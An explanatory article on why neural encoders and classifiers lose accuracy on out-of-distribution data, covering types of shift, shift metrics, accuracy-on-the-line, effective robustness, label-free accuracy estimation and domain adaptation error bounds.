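# How neural encoders and decoders fail on inputs unlike their training data, and whether transfer learning, ensembles and multi-task training help

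## Encoders, decoders and inputs unlike the training data

A neural encoder is a network, or the first part of one, that maps an input such as a photograph or a brain recording to a vector of numbers called learned features. A second part turns these features into a result. This part is called a head if it is a small final layer that outputs a prediction, and a decoder if it reconstructs the input or produces a rich output such as text or movement. Encoders, heads and decoders all get their weights from training examples and tend to lose accuracy on inputs that differ from those examples. Engineers commonly try to reduce this loss with transfer learning, ensembles or multi-task training.

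A classifier that sorts photographs into cats and dogs might be trained only on daylight pictures and later used with a garden camera that runs all night. Its encoder f takes a photograph x and returns a feature vector h = f(x), perhaps several hundred numbers long. The head computes a weighted sum of those numbers, s = w·h + b, and converts it into a probability that the animal is a dog, 1/(1 + e^(−s)). Training adjusts the encoder, w and b together until the right answers get high probability on the training photographs. The classifier computes a probability in the same way for every night image, whatever the camera has picked up.

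A decoder is a network that replaces the head and reconstructs the photograph from h. This is the older use of the terms. *Representation Learning* (2012) defines the encoder as the function from input to feature vector, and the decoder as the function from feature space back to input space, which produces a reconstruction. The pair is called an autoencoder. Its design or training has to stop it from simply copying its input, because a perfect copier would have zero reconstruction error on every input without having learned anything about photographs.

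Heads can be very small. The classification head in *Next-Embedding Prediction Makes Strong Vision Learners* (2025) applies a single linear layer to one vector from the encoder's output. Tasks that require an answer for every pixel need a more complex component, and whether it is called a head or a decoder is partly a matter of convention.

The distinction between encoder and head matters when a model makes an error, because either part may be the cause. The encoder may map a cat photographed in the dark to a vector far from those of cats photographed in daylight, and no head fitted to the daylight vectors can then be expected to decode it correctly. Or the encoder may represent the cat well, but the head may rely on features of the lawn behind it.

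### Kinds of shift

A classifier's training data come from a distribution p, and the data it is used on come from a distribution q. Both are joint distributions over inputs x and correct answers y. Distribution shift is any difference between p and q. An input is in-distribution (ID) if it comes from the same source as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from a different source.

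Kouw and Loog (2018), in *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning*, classify the simple cases of dataset shift by factoring the joint distribution as either p(y|x)p(x) or p(x|y)p(y) and letting only one factor change.

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes, so q(x) differs from p(x), but the right answer for any given input stays the same. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, give the example of a vision model moving from day to night. A dog looks different in a night image, but the correct label is still "dog".

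In label shift, which Kouw and Loog call prior shift, the proportions of the classes change but each class looks the same as before. For example, the camera might move to a kennel where dogs outnumber cats nine to one.

In concept shift, the inputs stay the same but the right answers change. Kouw and Loog's example is a prognosis for flu patients in which doctors later count additional outcomes as "complications". The same would happen to the classifier if its owner decided that small dogs should be labelled as cats. Concept shift is the hardest kind to correct because it requires new labelled examples, whereas under covariate or label shift an engineer can reweight the old examples without a fully labelled set of new ones.

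Real shifts often combine these. At night the garden is darker, and a larger share of the animals in it may be cats because the dogs are asleep indoors. Kouw and Loog warn that learning across such a mixture will often be impossible unless the old and new data have some further relation that a method can exploit. Papers also use the terms differently. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) uses "concept shift" for the arrival of new classes, and Hodge and colleagues illustrate "label shift" with a new class, so readers have to check which sense a paper uses.

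*Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry, 2024) also classifies shifts by whether the new data contain anything that the training source could not reasonably have produced. If they do, the shift is out-of-support, as when a model trained only on daytime photographs is given night photographs. If the new data only change how often familiar inputs or combinations appear, the shift is in-support.

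Their in-support example also uses cats and dogs. Suppose that 90% of the cats in the training photographs are indoors and 90% of the dogs are outdoors. The setting is then a spurious feature, because it predicts the right answer in the training data but not in general. A classifier that used only the setting would be right 90% of the time. If the proportions were reversed, the same classifier would be right only 10% of the time, even though the training data contained every combination of animal and setting.

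Reweighting the training data can imitate a change in how common its inputs are, but it can't supply inputs that are missing. Each training example x gets the weight q(x)/p(x). An outdoor cat, nine times as common after the reversal, gets weight 9, and an indoor cat gets 1/9. For a night photograph, p(x) is zero, so the ratio is undefined and there is no training example to weight.

Support mismatch also makes the usual definition of concept shift unreliable. Earlier theory measured concept shift by averaging the disagreement between the old and new labelling rules over a set of inputs. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, point out that the training distribution does not determine the old rule where it produces no inputs, so the average can take any value. They instead compare each new input with nearby training inputs. The problem matters more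 for a new medical scanner, where the same shade of grey may no longer represent the same tissue, than for cats and dogs, where everyone knows that nightfall does not change the species.

The word "reasonably" makes the boundary between the two sorts of shift a matter of judgement. Dusk is between day and night, and if the training set held one outdoor cat among a million photographs, calling outdoor cats "familiar" would be hard to justify. Cohen-Wang and colleagues note that natural shifts are seldom purely in-support. Their division also does not match the earlier names. They class covariate shift as typically in-support, but they treat the shift from day to night, which is a covariate shift by Hodge and colleagues' account, as out-of-support.

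### What reliability means

Accuracy alone does not make a model reliable. In *Plex*, Tran, Liu and colleagues (2022) borrow the term "reliability" from engineering and ask that a model represent its own uncertainty, generalize robustly to new conditions and adapt efficiently to new data. For a network already in use, the first two requirements amount to three properties.

There are three goals for a model given inputs unlike its training data. The first is to stay accurate, so that a classifier still tells cats from dogs at night or a decoder still reconstructs the picture closely. The second is calibration, the agreement between a model's confidence and how often it is right. Of all the photographs on which the classifier is 80% confident, it should get about 80% right. The third is to signal when an input is unfamiliar, so that a person or a fallback system can take over. This usually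 means comparing a score with a threshold. The score may be as simple as the classifier's highest probability or, for an autoencoder, the size of the reconstruction error. Signalling matters to safety engineers because, as Hodge and colleagues explain, a vehicle's safety case holds only for the conditions its designers assumed, and a sign detector built for Europe is outside those conditions when the sign is Chinese.

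A classifier can have one of these properties without the others. If half the animals are dogs, a classifier that answers "50%" to every photograph is perfectly calibrated but useless. One that is right on 85% of night photographs but gives 99% confidence to each is fairly accurate but badly calibrated. If a fox walks past, the head still has to divide its probability between cat and dog. Neither answer is right, so the owner needs a signal that the photograph is unlike the training data.

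Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, trained the same kind of network twice on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, once in the standard way and once with CutMix, which pastes patches of one training image into another. The CutMix network was better at flagging handwritten digits as foreign to the task, but worse at giving low confidence to its own mistakes on ordinary test photographs. The latter ability, called failure prediction, depends on how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. It is separate from calibration, which is how closely the network's stated confidence matches its actual accuracy.

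According to *ClusterMine* (2025), an ideal detector should flag new classes but not changes in appearance. By that standard, it should flag the fox and not the cat in the dark. But if the classifier mislabels cats in the dark, its owner would surely want a warning, and this detector would not give one.

Checking a model's uncertainty estimates beforehand does not ensure that they will be reliable on unfamiliar inputs. *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (2024) observes that an uncertainty estimate is an output of the model, so it depends on how well the model generalizes. For example, calibration verified on daytime photographs may not hold for photographs taken at night.

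### The three remedies

In the form of transfer learning most relevant here, developers first pre-train an encoder on a large, broad dataset, then attach a new head and train on the daytime photographs of cats and dogs. Fine-tuning continues to train all the weights, while linear probing freezes the encoder and trains only a linear head. Freezing is common in current work on images. *A Controlled Study of Self-Supervised Image and Video Pretraining under Limited Resources* (2026) discards the heads and decoders used in pre-training, freezes the rest, and trains small new heads for tasks that range from classification to tracking. *DINOv3* (2025), which introduces a large image encoder, also tests its features frozen. *PMT* (2026) pairs a frozen encoder with a trainable decoder that marks out objects, so one encoder can serve many tasks in parallel, but its features cannot adapt to any of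 them.

Pre-training may help with poor light because a broad dataset probably contains dimly lit pictures. The encoder may already represent dim and bright pictures of a cat similarly, which would give a head trained on daytime photographs a fair chance of recognising cats at night. There is less reason to expect pre-training to stop the head from relying on lawns, since a head that uses the lawn still does well on the training photographs.

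Ensembles combine several networks. For a deep ensemble, developers train the networks separately, usually from different random starting weights, run all of them on each input and average the predictions. If three networks give a night photograph dog probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4, the ensemble's answer is 0.6. Separate networks may make different mistakes, and averaging cancels some of them. Disagreement between the networks is also a sign that the prediction may be wrong. Averaging doesn't remove mistakes that all the networks share, and networks trained on the same photographs may well share many. Both training and using an ensemble take more computation as the number of networks grows.

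Weight averaging avoids the extra computation of running several networks, because developers average the networks' weights and keep only the single network that results. This differs from averaging predictions because a network's output is not a linear function of its weights, and there is no general guarantee that a network halfway between two good ones will work well. In practice, the networks usually share a pre-trained starting point. One variant, which Cohen-Wang and colleagues discuss for both kinds of averaging, combines a fine-tuned network with the pre-trained one it came from. The pre-trained network can already do the task from a text description, and it was not trained on the biased photographs, so it could not have learned their particular biases.

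In multi-task training, developers train one shared encoder on several tasks at once, with a separate head for each. The classifier, for example, might also have to trace the animal's outline and estimate the distance to every point in the scene. Yu, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Unleashing the Power of Multi-Task Learning*, write the objective as the sum of the tasks' losses plus a penalty term that ties their weights together. The goal is to do well on all the tasks, whereas transfer learning usually trains on tasks in sequence to do well on the last one.

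Yu and colleagues offer three overlapping reasons why multi-task training might help. Extra tasks rule out encoders that suit only one task, which limits overfitting. They also push the network towards features that help predict more than one kind of answer. Finally, a feature that is hard to learn from one task may be easy to learn from another. A patch of lawn can help a network label an image "dog" but doesn't help it trace the dog's outline, so adding the outlining task encourages the encoder to represent the animal itself. However, the head may not use that information. The tasks can also compete for the encoder's capacity, so training on one may lower accuracy on another, which researchers call negative transfer.

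### What each kind of evidence can establish

The standard guarantee that a model's error on new data will stay close to its error on the training data assumes that both come from the same distribution. Kouw and Loog show that the guarantee no longer holds when they don't. Guarantees across two distributions need a further assumption, such as that a single classifier could do well on both. Cohen-Wang and colleagues prove their theorem for logistic regression, which is in effect a head without a trainable encoder, so they had to test whether a deep network behaves the same way.

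Controlled experiments can establish what caused a loss of accuracy, because the experimenters know exactly what changed. In one experiment, the same authors tinted photographs so that colour was correlated with the class in training but not in the test. In another, they turned the test photographs upside down. However, an artificial change such as a tint may be a poor substitute for a natural one such as nightfall.

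Comparing many models shows whether a pattern holds across designs. Cohen-Wang and colleagues compared the effective robustness of 78 image classifiers trained from scratch with that of 55 pre-trained ones. Effective robustness is out-of-distribution accuracy above what a model's in-distribution accuracy would predict. Models in such comparisons differ in size, data and training method at once, so it is hard to attribute a difference between them to any one factor.

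A field record, such as a hospital's log of a diagnostic system's errors, shows that a failure happened in real use and how much it mattered there. The cause is usually harder to identify. When a hospital installs a new MRI scanner, to take Kouw and Loog's example, the vendor, calibration and imaging protocol may all change at once, and the patients may have changed too.

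## Measuring the shift and the accuracy it costs

When the garden camera starts sending night photographs, the owner of the cat-and-dog classifier can measure how much they differ from the training photographs and how many more mistakes the classifier makes on them. Measuring the difference requires only the photographs, but counting the mistakes normally requires labels too. Neither measurement replaces the other, because a small difference can cause more mistakes than a large one.

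### How far apart the data are

The most direct way to measure the shift is to train a second classifier to tell old data from new. The engineer labels each training photograph 0 and each new one 1, fits the second classifier on part of the combined data and tests it on the rest. A common score is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen new photograph gets a higher output than a randomly chosen old one. A score of 0.5 means this classifier cannot distinguish the two sets, and 1 means it separates them completely. A restricted form of the same test gives the divergence term in a standard theoretical bound on error.

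The score reflects whichever cue separates the sets most easily, which may have nothing to do with cats and dogs. If the night camera prints the date in a corner of each picture, the score will be close to 1 even if the animals look the same. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) documents a related problem in OOD detectors that researchers fit to examples of foreign data. Part of the gain from fitting came from recognising the particular foreign dataset, so it did not carry over to others. Fitting to more datasets at once reduced that part of the gain, which was still shrinking when the benchmarks had no more datasets to add.

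A score near 0.5 is also ambiguous, because the second classifier may be too weak. Low separation can still be informative about a benchmark. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) scored the domains of standard benchmarks against one another and found that domains from the same benchmark clustered together, which suggests some popular tests of generalization involve fairly mild shifts for a large pre-trained model.

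Engineers usually compute the other common measures on feature vectors. Suppose the encoder turns old photographs into vectors h and new ones into vectors g. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares the average similarity within each set with the average similarity between the sets:

MMD² = E[k(h, h′)] + E[k(g, g′)] − 2E[k(h, g)]

Here h′ and g′ are further independent draws from the two sets, and k is a similarity function. A typical choice is k(h, g) = exp(−‖h − g‖²/2σ²), which equals 1 for identical vectors and falls towards 0 as they move apart. With this k, the MMD is zero only if the two distributions are the same. The measure becomes insensitive if the width σ is far smaller than the usual distance between vectors, because every pair then looks dissimilar, or far larger, because every pair then looks alike.

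The Fréchet distance summarises each set by its mean μ and covariance matrix Σ:

d² = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^(1/2))

The first term grows when the mean of the features moves, and the second when their spread or orientation changes. The formula is exact for Gaussian distributions. For others, it does not detect changes that leave the means and covariances the same, such as one broad cluster splitting into two.

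The Mahalanobis distance applies to a single input, which makes it useful for raising an alarm about one photograph:

d(g) = √((g − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (g − μ))

It measures how far g is from the training mean in units of the training data's spread. For example, if two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 5, a photograph that is 5 above the mean on both is five standard deviations from the mean on the first and one on the second. Its distance is therefore √(25 + 1), or about 5.1.

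Cosine distance, 1 − (g·μ)/(‖g‖‖μ‖), compares only the directions of g and μ. If darkness halved every feature of a typical cat photograph, the cosine distance would be zero, even though the head's weighted sum would shrink and its confidence would change. Researchers have used cosine distance to predict when a decoder will fail on brain recordings.

All of these feature distances depend on an encoder that may be failing. In the earlier example, the share of cats indoors falls from 90% to 10% and the share of dogs indoors rises from 10% to 90%. If half the animals are cats, half the photographs are indoors both before and after the change. An encoder that represents only the setting therefore produces the same distribution of features, and every distance computed from it is zero, even though a classifier built on those features now gets most of its answers wrong.

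*Position* (Li, Lu and colleagues) argues generally that a classifier trained only on in-distribution classes cannot be expected to identify foreign inputs, because nothing in its training required it to represent what makes them foreign. To measure how much the encoder's training matters, *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) applied 21 OOD detectors, including some based on Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour distances, to 56 ResNet-50 networks trained on the same photographs by different methods. Average detection improved with classification accuracy up to the standard network's 76%, then declined slightly for networks whose more elaborate training had pushed accuracy higher. Some of those training methods compressed the features, so that familiar and foreign inputs overlapped more. Detectors based on the geometry of the features held up better than those based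 on the network's outputs, but no detector was best for every network.

Using a separate encoder avoids the circularity, but it may measure differences that don't affect the failing network. Even a perfect distance would only bound the change in accuracy. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) gives the typical form of the classical guarantees: the gap between a model's accuracies on two distributions is at most some distance between them. With a distance of 0.3, a classifier that is right 90% of the time on old data could be right anywhere from 60% to 100% of the time on new data. Finding where it falls in that range requires measuring its accuracy on the new data.

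### Accuracy on the line

The obvious measure of damage on a labelled sample of new photographs is the drop in accuracy. *What Paired Evaluations Reveal Under Visual Perturbations* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that this drop is a net figure, equal to the share of images that go from right to wrong minus the share that go from wrong to right. A five-point drop could mean that five images in a hundred went from right to wrong, or that fifteen did and ten went the other way. The drop also leaves out changes in confidence, so an image can stay correctly classified while its confidence falls below the threshold for accepting the answer.

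Comparing models by how much accuracy they lose can also mislead. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, imagine one model that scores 80% on the standard test and 75% on a shifted one, and another that scores 90% and 76%. The second is more accurate on the shifted data but loses 14 points, while the first loses 5. Which is more robust depends on how much accuracy models with the same standard test scores usually lose.

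To find out what is ordinary, they evaluated 204 models in 213 test conditions. The models all classified images from ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. One shifted test was ImageNetV2, whose collectors tried to repeat the procedure used for the original test set. All 78 standard models did worse on ImageNetV2 than on the original, but their accuracies on the two tests fell almost exactly on a line, with an r² of 1.00 to two decimal places. For ObjectNet, which shows objects in a variety of unusual scenes, the r² was 0.95.

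Miller and colleagues extended this to more than 3,000 models and several other kinds of data. Their line is straight on a probit scale. The probit of an accuracy is Φ⁻¹(accuracy), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. It stretches the ends of the scale, so that going from 98% to 99% counts for more than going from 50% to 51%. (Taori and colleagues used the logit, which has a similar shape.) The relation is then

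Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) = slope × Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) + intercept

For 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the line explained 99.5% of the variance in accuracy on a newly collected test set. For 162 models that classify satellite images, tested on images from later years and on the region where each model did worst, it explained 98.4%. The fit was looser for photographs from wildlife cameras in new places, where the line explained 88% of the variance for pre-trained models and 54% for models trained from scratch.

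More surprisingly, nearest-neighbour methods and random forests fell on the same line as deep networks, and ensembles generally do too. When Miller and colleagues changed a network's size, stopped its training early or gave it as little as 1% of the training data, the network moved along the line and stayed close to it.

They also offer a simple model that produces such a line. Suppose two equally common classes have feature vectors that form spherical Gaussian clouds around μ and −μ, with standard deviation σ. A linear classifier with weights w is right with probability Φ(w·μ/(σ‖w‖)), so the probit of its accuracy is the signal it picks up divided by the noise. Let the shift multiply μ by α, multiply σ by γ and move the class centres slightly in a random direction. The first two changes multiply every classifier's probit accuracy by α/γ, whatever its weights. The random move can raise or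 lower accuracy, but its effect shrinks in proportion to 1/√d in d dimensions, because a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any fixed w when d is large. With many features, all linear classifiers therefore lie close to a line of slope α/γ.

This line passes through the origin, whereas the formula for real datasets needs an intercept, so the model only partly explains the regularity. The model also predicts that the linear fit should weaken if the shift changes the shape of the clouds. Adding ordinary Gaussian noise to CIFAR-10 test images changes the shape, and the fit was poor (R² = 0.44). When the researchers instead added noise with the same covariance as the images, R² rose to 0.93.

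### Effective robustness

Taori and colleagues define a model's effective robustness as its actual OOD accuracy minus β(x), the OOD accuracy that the line predicts for a model with ID accuracy x.

For example, let the slope be 1 and the intercept −0.5. A model with 80% ID accuracy has a probit of 0.842. Subtracting 0.5 gives 0.342, so the predicted OOD accuracy is Φ(0.342), or 63.4%. If the model scores 70% on the shifted data, it has 6.6 points of effective robustness.

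An ordinary model on the line might start at 80% ID and 63.4% OOD accuracy, then reach 84% and 68.9% after longer training. Its OOD accuracy has improved by more than five points, but its effective robustness is still zero because the line predicts 68.9% for any model at 84%. The raw gap between the two accuracies is misleading because it shrinks as a model moves up the line, from almost 17 points at 80% ID accuracy to under 8 at 95%, where the line predicts 87.4% OOD accuracy.

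A developer can raise effective robustness without improving the model. Miller and colleagues point out that mixing a model with random guessing moves it above the line. If the 80% model guesses at random half the time on a ten-class problem, its ID accuracy becomes 45% and its OOD accuracy 36.7%. The line predicts an OOD accuracy of only 26.6% for a model with 45% ID accuracy, so the mixed model has about ten points of effective robustness.

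For this reason Taori and colleagues also report relative robustness, the change in OOD accuracy that an intervention causes. The two measures can have opposite signs. Networks trained to resist adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to cause errors, averaged 6.7 points of effective robustness to small changes between video frames. Their relative robustness averaged −8.5 points, so on average networks without this training were more accurate on such video.

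Few interventions passed both tests on natural shifts. The main exception was training on much larger and more varied datasets, but this was unreliable. One network trained on 300 million images had slightly negative effective robustness on ImageNetV2, and the best large-data model's accuracy there fell by 7.5 points instead of the expected 8.6.

Robustness to artificial changes was also a poor guide to robustness on ImageNetV2. Across the non-standard models, effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness to corruptions such as blur and simulated fog, and about zero with effective robustness to adversarial attacks. Synthetic corruptions may be more useful for finding images that classifiers are likely to get wrong than for choosing models. Wei and colleagues ranked photographs by how much probability a classifier kept on the right answer when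 they corrupted the image. They tested the ranking on two existing datasets of the same photographs, rephotographed from a screen and from prints. On average across 44 classifiers, the riskiest fifth of images contained 67% of the failures under mild screen conditions and 45% under mild print conditions. Ranking by confidence on the clean image found 58% and 36%.

### Where the line fails

Miller and colleagues had already found a clear exception in Camelyon17, a dataset for recognising tumours in tissue images. Its test images come from a hospital absent from the training data. Models with 95% ID accuracy scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% at the new hospital, so ID accuracy would be almost no help to a hospital choosing between them.

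Wenzel, Dittadi and colleagues (2022), in *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*, examined how common such exceptions are. They grouped 36 datasets into ten tasks with shared labels, which gave 172 pairs, each with one training dataset and one shifted test set. They fine-tuned more than 31,000 networks from nine pre-trained architectures, varying the learning rate, the data augmentation and the number of training examples.

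OOD accuracy rose clearly with ID accuracy in only some of the pairs. In others, networks with nearly the same ID accuracy had very different OOD accuracies, forming a vertical line on the plot. In a third group, every network did badly on the shifted data, however accurate it was on the original data, and the rest showed no visible trend. Wenzel and colleagues never found that OOD accuracy fell as ID accuracy rose. They concluded that maximising ID accuracy was still a good strategy, and it was the best single predictor of OOD accuracy among the measures they could compute from the training distribution alone.

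Accuracy on other shifted datasets for the same task predicted OOD accuracy better still, and added information beyond ID accuracy. So an owner may learn more by labelling a few hundred pictures from another garden's night camera than by labelling another thousand daytime ones. However, two OOD scores can rise together merely because both follow ID accuracy. To account for this, *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) first predicts each OOD score from ID accuracy, then correlates the residuals.

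Other measures were less reliable. Better calibration was associated with higher OOD accuracy on one wildlife-camera task but lower OOD accuracy on satellite images, so a rule learned on either task would have given wrong predictions on the other.

In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) found cases where OOD accuracy falls as ID accuracy rises, and explained why Wenzel and colleagues missed them. They took ten pre-trained encoders for Camelyon17 that differed only in their random seeds, froze them, and trained 1,000 linear heads for between one and ten passes through the data. For nearly every encoder, the heads with higher ID accuracy tended to have lower accuracy at the new hospital. The differences in ID accuracy were small, so they trained another 24,000 heads with a penalty that pushed heads to rely on different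 features. These heads covered a wider range of ID accuracy and showed clearly that OOD accuracy rose with ID accuracy up to a point, then fell.

When they plotted only the ordinary heads trained for ten passes, with all ten encoders on one graph, the falling pattern disappeared and the vertical line from the earlier study reappeared. Differences between encoders had hidden the trade-off within each one. They also found inverse patterns, to varying extents, in four of five further datasets. In such cases, a developer who follows the usual advice and keeps the version with the best ID accuracy will discard the best OOD model.

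An inverse pattern arises when a feature helps on the old data and misleads on the new. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can also produce this pattern. The model has to use the irrelevant features to fit the noise, which brings no real improvement and lowers its accuracy when those features change.

Rising lines are frequent, though they should be less so if spurious features are as common as many researchers believe. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to the benchmarks' design. Suppose 80% of the cats in the new photographs are still indoors and 80% of the dogs are still outdoors. A classifier that uses the setting still benefits from it, and the benchmark shows a rising line. Relying on the setting lowers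 accuracy only if the association weakens enough or reverses, and a benchmark where this happens should not show a strong positive correlation. By that standard, most leading benchmarks are unsuitable for testing whether a method removes spurious features. They may still test other things fairly, such as whether a model copes with a new camera.

A benchmark's average can also hide harmful shifts. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained up to 4,200 models per dataset and searched each OOD test set for the subset on which accuracy was most negatively correlated with ID accuracy. Across models, the correlation was 0.86 on a full set of 71,433 chest X-ray images but −0.60 on a subset of 55,000 of them. The remaining quarter of the images must therefore have produced the positive correlation in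 the full set.

A search like this will find some negative correlation by luck, so the researchers picked the images using one group of models and measured the correlation on another. The correlation stayed negative even when the two groups had different architectures, though its strength changed. Images chosen at random kept the positive trend, and the images that models most often got wrong showed almost none, so the subsets are not merely collections of hard or mislabelled pictures. The size of the effect varies widely. In PACS, a set of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, the clearly negative subset held only about 6% of the images.

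The same study tested whether distance from the training images could identify the OOD images on which models with higher ID accuracy did worse. The researchers selected the OOD images farthest from the training images in the feature space of CLIP, a network trained on pictures and their captions. Accuracy on those images mostly still rose with ID accuracy, so the images on which better models did worse were not especially far from the training images, at least in CLIP's feature space.

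### What comparisons across models leave open

ID and OOD accuracy may rise together across models because better features improve both, so the line through those models does not show that raising ID accuracy raises OOD accuracy. A developer could, for instance, raise ID accuracy with a model that recognizes dogs by the lawn behind them. Training experiments that change one thing at a time are stronger evidence. When Taori and colleagues trained models on fractions of ImageNet from a half down to a thirty-second, accuracy fell but effective robustness stayed the same. This shows that adding pictures of the same kind moves a model along the line, but not why some much larger datasets move models off it.

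The trend also depends on which models researchers compare. Earlier comparisons had found that more accurate classifiers were better at detecting inputs unlike their training data, but those comparisons varied architecture, size and training together. Krumpl and colleagues kept architecture and data fixed and found almost no overall correlation between accuracy and detection.

A scatter plot of whole networks also can't show whether the encoder or the head is responsible. Teney and colleagues learned more by freezing their encoders. Among heads on the same encoder, higher ID accuracy tended to come with lower accuracy at the new hospital, which suggests that the trade-off depends on which features the head uses. Encoders with similar ID accuracy also differed in accuracy at the new hospital, so some of the variation came from the encoders too.

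Accuracy may drop because the new images are harder for any current model, or because training tied the model to quirks of the old ones. Miller and colleagues tried to separate these explanations by taking networks trained on ImageNet and testing them on CIFAR-10 and its newer version. These networks had no CIFAR-10 training, so they should not favour either set. They lost less accuracy between the two sets than CIFAR-10 models did, but they still lost some, which suggests that both explanations are partly right. People do about equally well on the old and new images.

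### Predicting accuracy without labels

The owner of a new camera usually has plenty of night photographs but no labels for them, so several methods try to estimate accuracy from the model's outputs. Average Thresholded Confidence (ATC), among the simplest, starts with labelled daytime photographs. If the classifier is right on 90% of them, ATC finds the confidence level that 90% of them exceed. If only 75% of the night photographs exceed that level, the estimated accuracy at night is 75%. Neighbourhood Invariance instead measures how often the model's answer stays the same when a photograph is altered slightly. COTT, a variant of Confidence Optimal Transport, compares the model's predictions on the night photographs with the proportions of the classes in the daytime ones.

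*Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) observes that when models' ID and OOD accuracies fall on a line, the rates at which pairs of models agree also fall on a line, with nearly the same slope and intercept. Measuring agreement requires no labels, so an engineer with several models can fit the line from their agreement rates and use it to estimate each model's OOD accuracy from its ID accuracy.

Label-free estimates of accuracy can miss a change in how inputs should be labelled. If the owner decides that small dogs now count as cats, the photographs and the model's outputs stay the same, so every label-free estimate stays the same while the true accuracy falls. These methods have to assume that such changes are small or leave some trace in the outputs.

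In *ODP-Bench*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested ten methods on 29 OOD datasets with 1,444 trained models. For each dataset, they computed the rank correlation between each method's scores and the models' true accuracies. A correlation of 1 means the method ranks the models correctly, 0 means its ranking is no better than random, and −1 means its ranking is exactly reversed. They counted a method as effective on a dataset if the correlation was above 0.7. The table shows results for the four methods that did best overall, and how many of the ten were effective.

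| Test data | ATC | Neighbourhood Invariance | Agreement | COTT | Effective, of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 with synthetic corruptions | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 9 |
| NICO++ (new backgrounds) | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 9 |
| ImageNetV2 (test set collected again) | 0.99 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 5 |
| iWildCam (new wildlife cameras) | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0 |
| Camelyon17 (new hospital) | 0.30 | −0.51 | −0.64 | 0.67 | 2 |
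| Waterbirds (birds on the unusual background) | 0.22 | −0.19 | 0.47 | −0.88 | 1 |
| CheXpert (X-rays of ill women) | 0.05 | −0.79 | −0.53 | −0.85 | 1 |

The methods did best on synthetic corruptions of CIFAR images, the test earlier papers had used most often. Results on natural shifts were uneven. Agreement ordered the models almost perfectly on ImageNetV2, where their accuracies on the original and shifted data fall almost exactly on a line, but tended to reverse the order on Camelyon17, where there is no such line. A model's owner would need to know which case applies before trusting the estimate, and that is hard to establish without labels.

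A high score in this table shows that a method can help choose among many models by ranking them. An owner with a single classifier needs to know how accurate it is, for example whether it is right 85% or 60% of the time at night, and a correct ranking does not provide that figure. Only a few of the ten methods estimate accuracy itself.

The worst results came from datasets that test a subgroup for which a spurious feature is misleading. In CelebA, a set of photographs of faces, most of the blond people in the training data are women. Models learn to use sex as a cue for hair colour and then confidently label blond men as not blond. A method that uses confidence to estimate accuracy will rate those models highly because of these confident errors. To check that spurious features were responsible, and not just testing on a subgroup, Yu and colleagues applied five of the methods separately to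 each class of object in PACS. The average correlation was between 0.64 and 0.79 for every class.

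## What theory says about networks on unfamiliar inputs

Theorists try to establish what must or cannot happen on any new data that meet stated conditions, whereas an experiment measures what happens on particular data, such as how much accuracy a classifier loses on one set of night photographs. Some theorists prove limits on the error of every classifier of a given kind. Others work out what a network trained by gradient descent will output when its input is far from anything in its training data.

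### A bound on the error

Theorists call the training distribution the source domain and the new distribution the target domain. The best-known guarantee for moving from one to the other comes from the computer scientist Shai Ben-David and colleagues, and Redko, Morvant and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory*, set it out in detail. It applies to any classifier h from a class H, such as all networks of a given design:

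target error(h) ≤ source error(h) + ½d + λ

The version for finite samples adds a term that shrinks as the number of photographs grows.

The divergence d measures how much the domains differ, using pairs of classifiers from H. Any two classifiers disagree on some fraction of source photographs and some fraction of target photographs, and d is twice the largest gap between these fractions for any pair in H. Measuring d doesn't require labels for the photographs, and engineers can estimate it by training a classifier to tell source photographs from target photographs.

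The last term, λ, is the smallest sum of source error and target error that any single classifier in H achieves.

The proof compares h with the best joint classifier, h*. On a target photograph, h can be wrong only if h* is wrong or the two disagree. Their disagreement rate on the target is at most ½d higher than on the source. On the source, they can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate there is at most the sum of their source errors. Adding these terms gives the bound.

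In the earlier example, cats go from mostly indoors to mostly outdoors, and dogs the other way. Suppose H contains just two classifiers, one that uses only the setting and one that always recognises the animal. They disagree on 10% of the old photographs and 90% of the new ones, so ½d is 0.8. The second classifier makes no errors on either set, so λ is 0. For the classifier that uses the setting, the bound is 0.1 + 0.8 + 0 = 0.9, which equals its error on the new photographs.

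The bound is usually looser than this. A richer class contains more pairs of classifiers that agree on the old data and disagree on the new, which raises d. Deep networks are so flexible that ½d may approach its maximum of 1 whenever the domains are easy to tell apart. The bound is then uninformative, because error can't exceed 100% anyway. A narrower class lowers d, but it may contain no classifier that does well on both domains, which raises λ.

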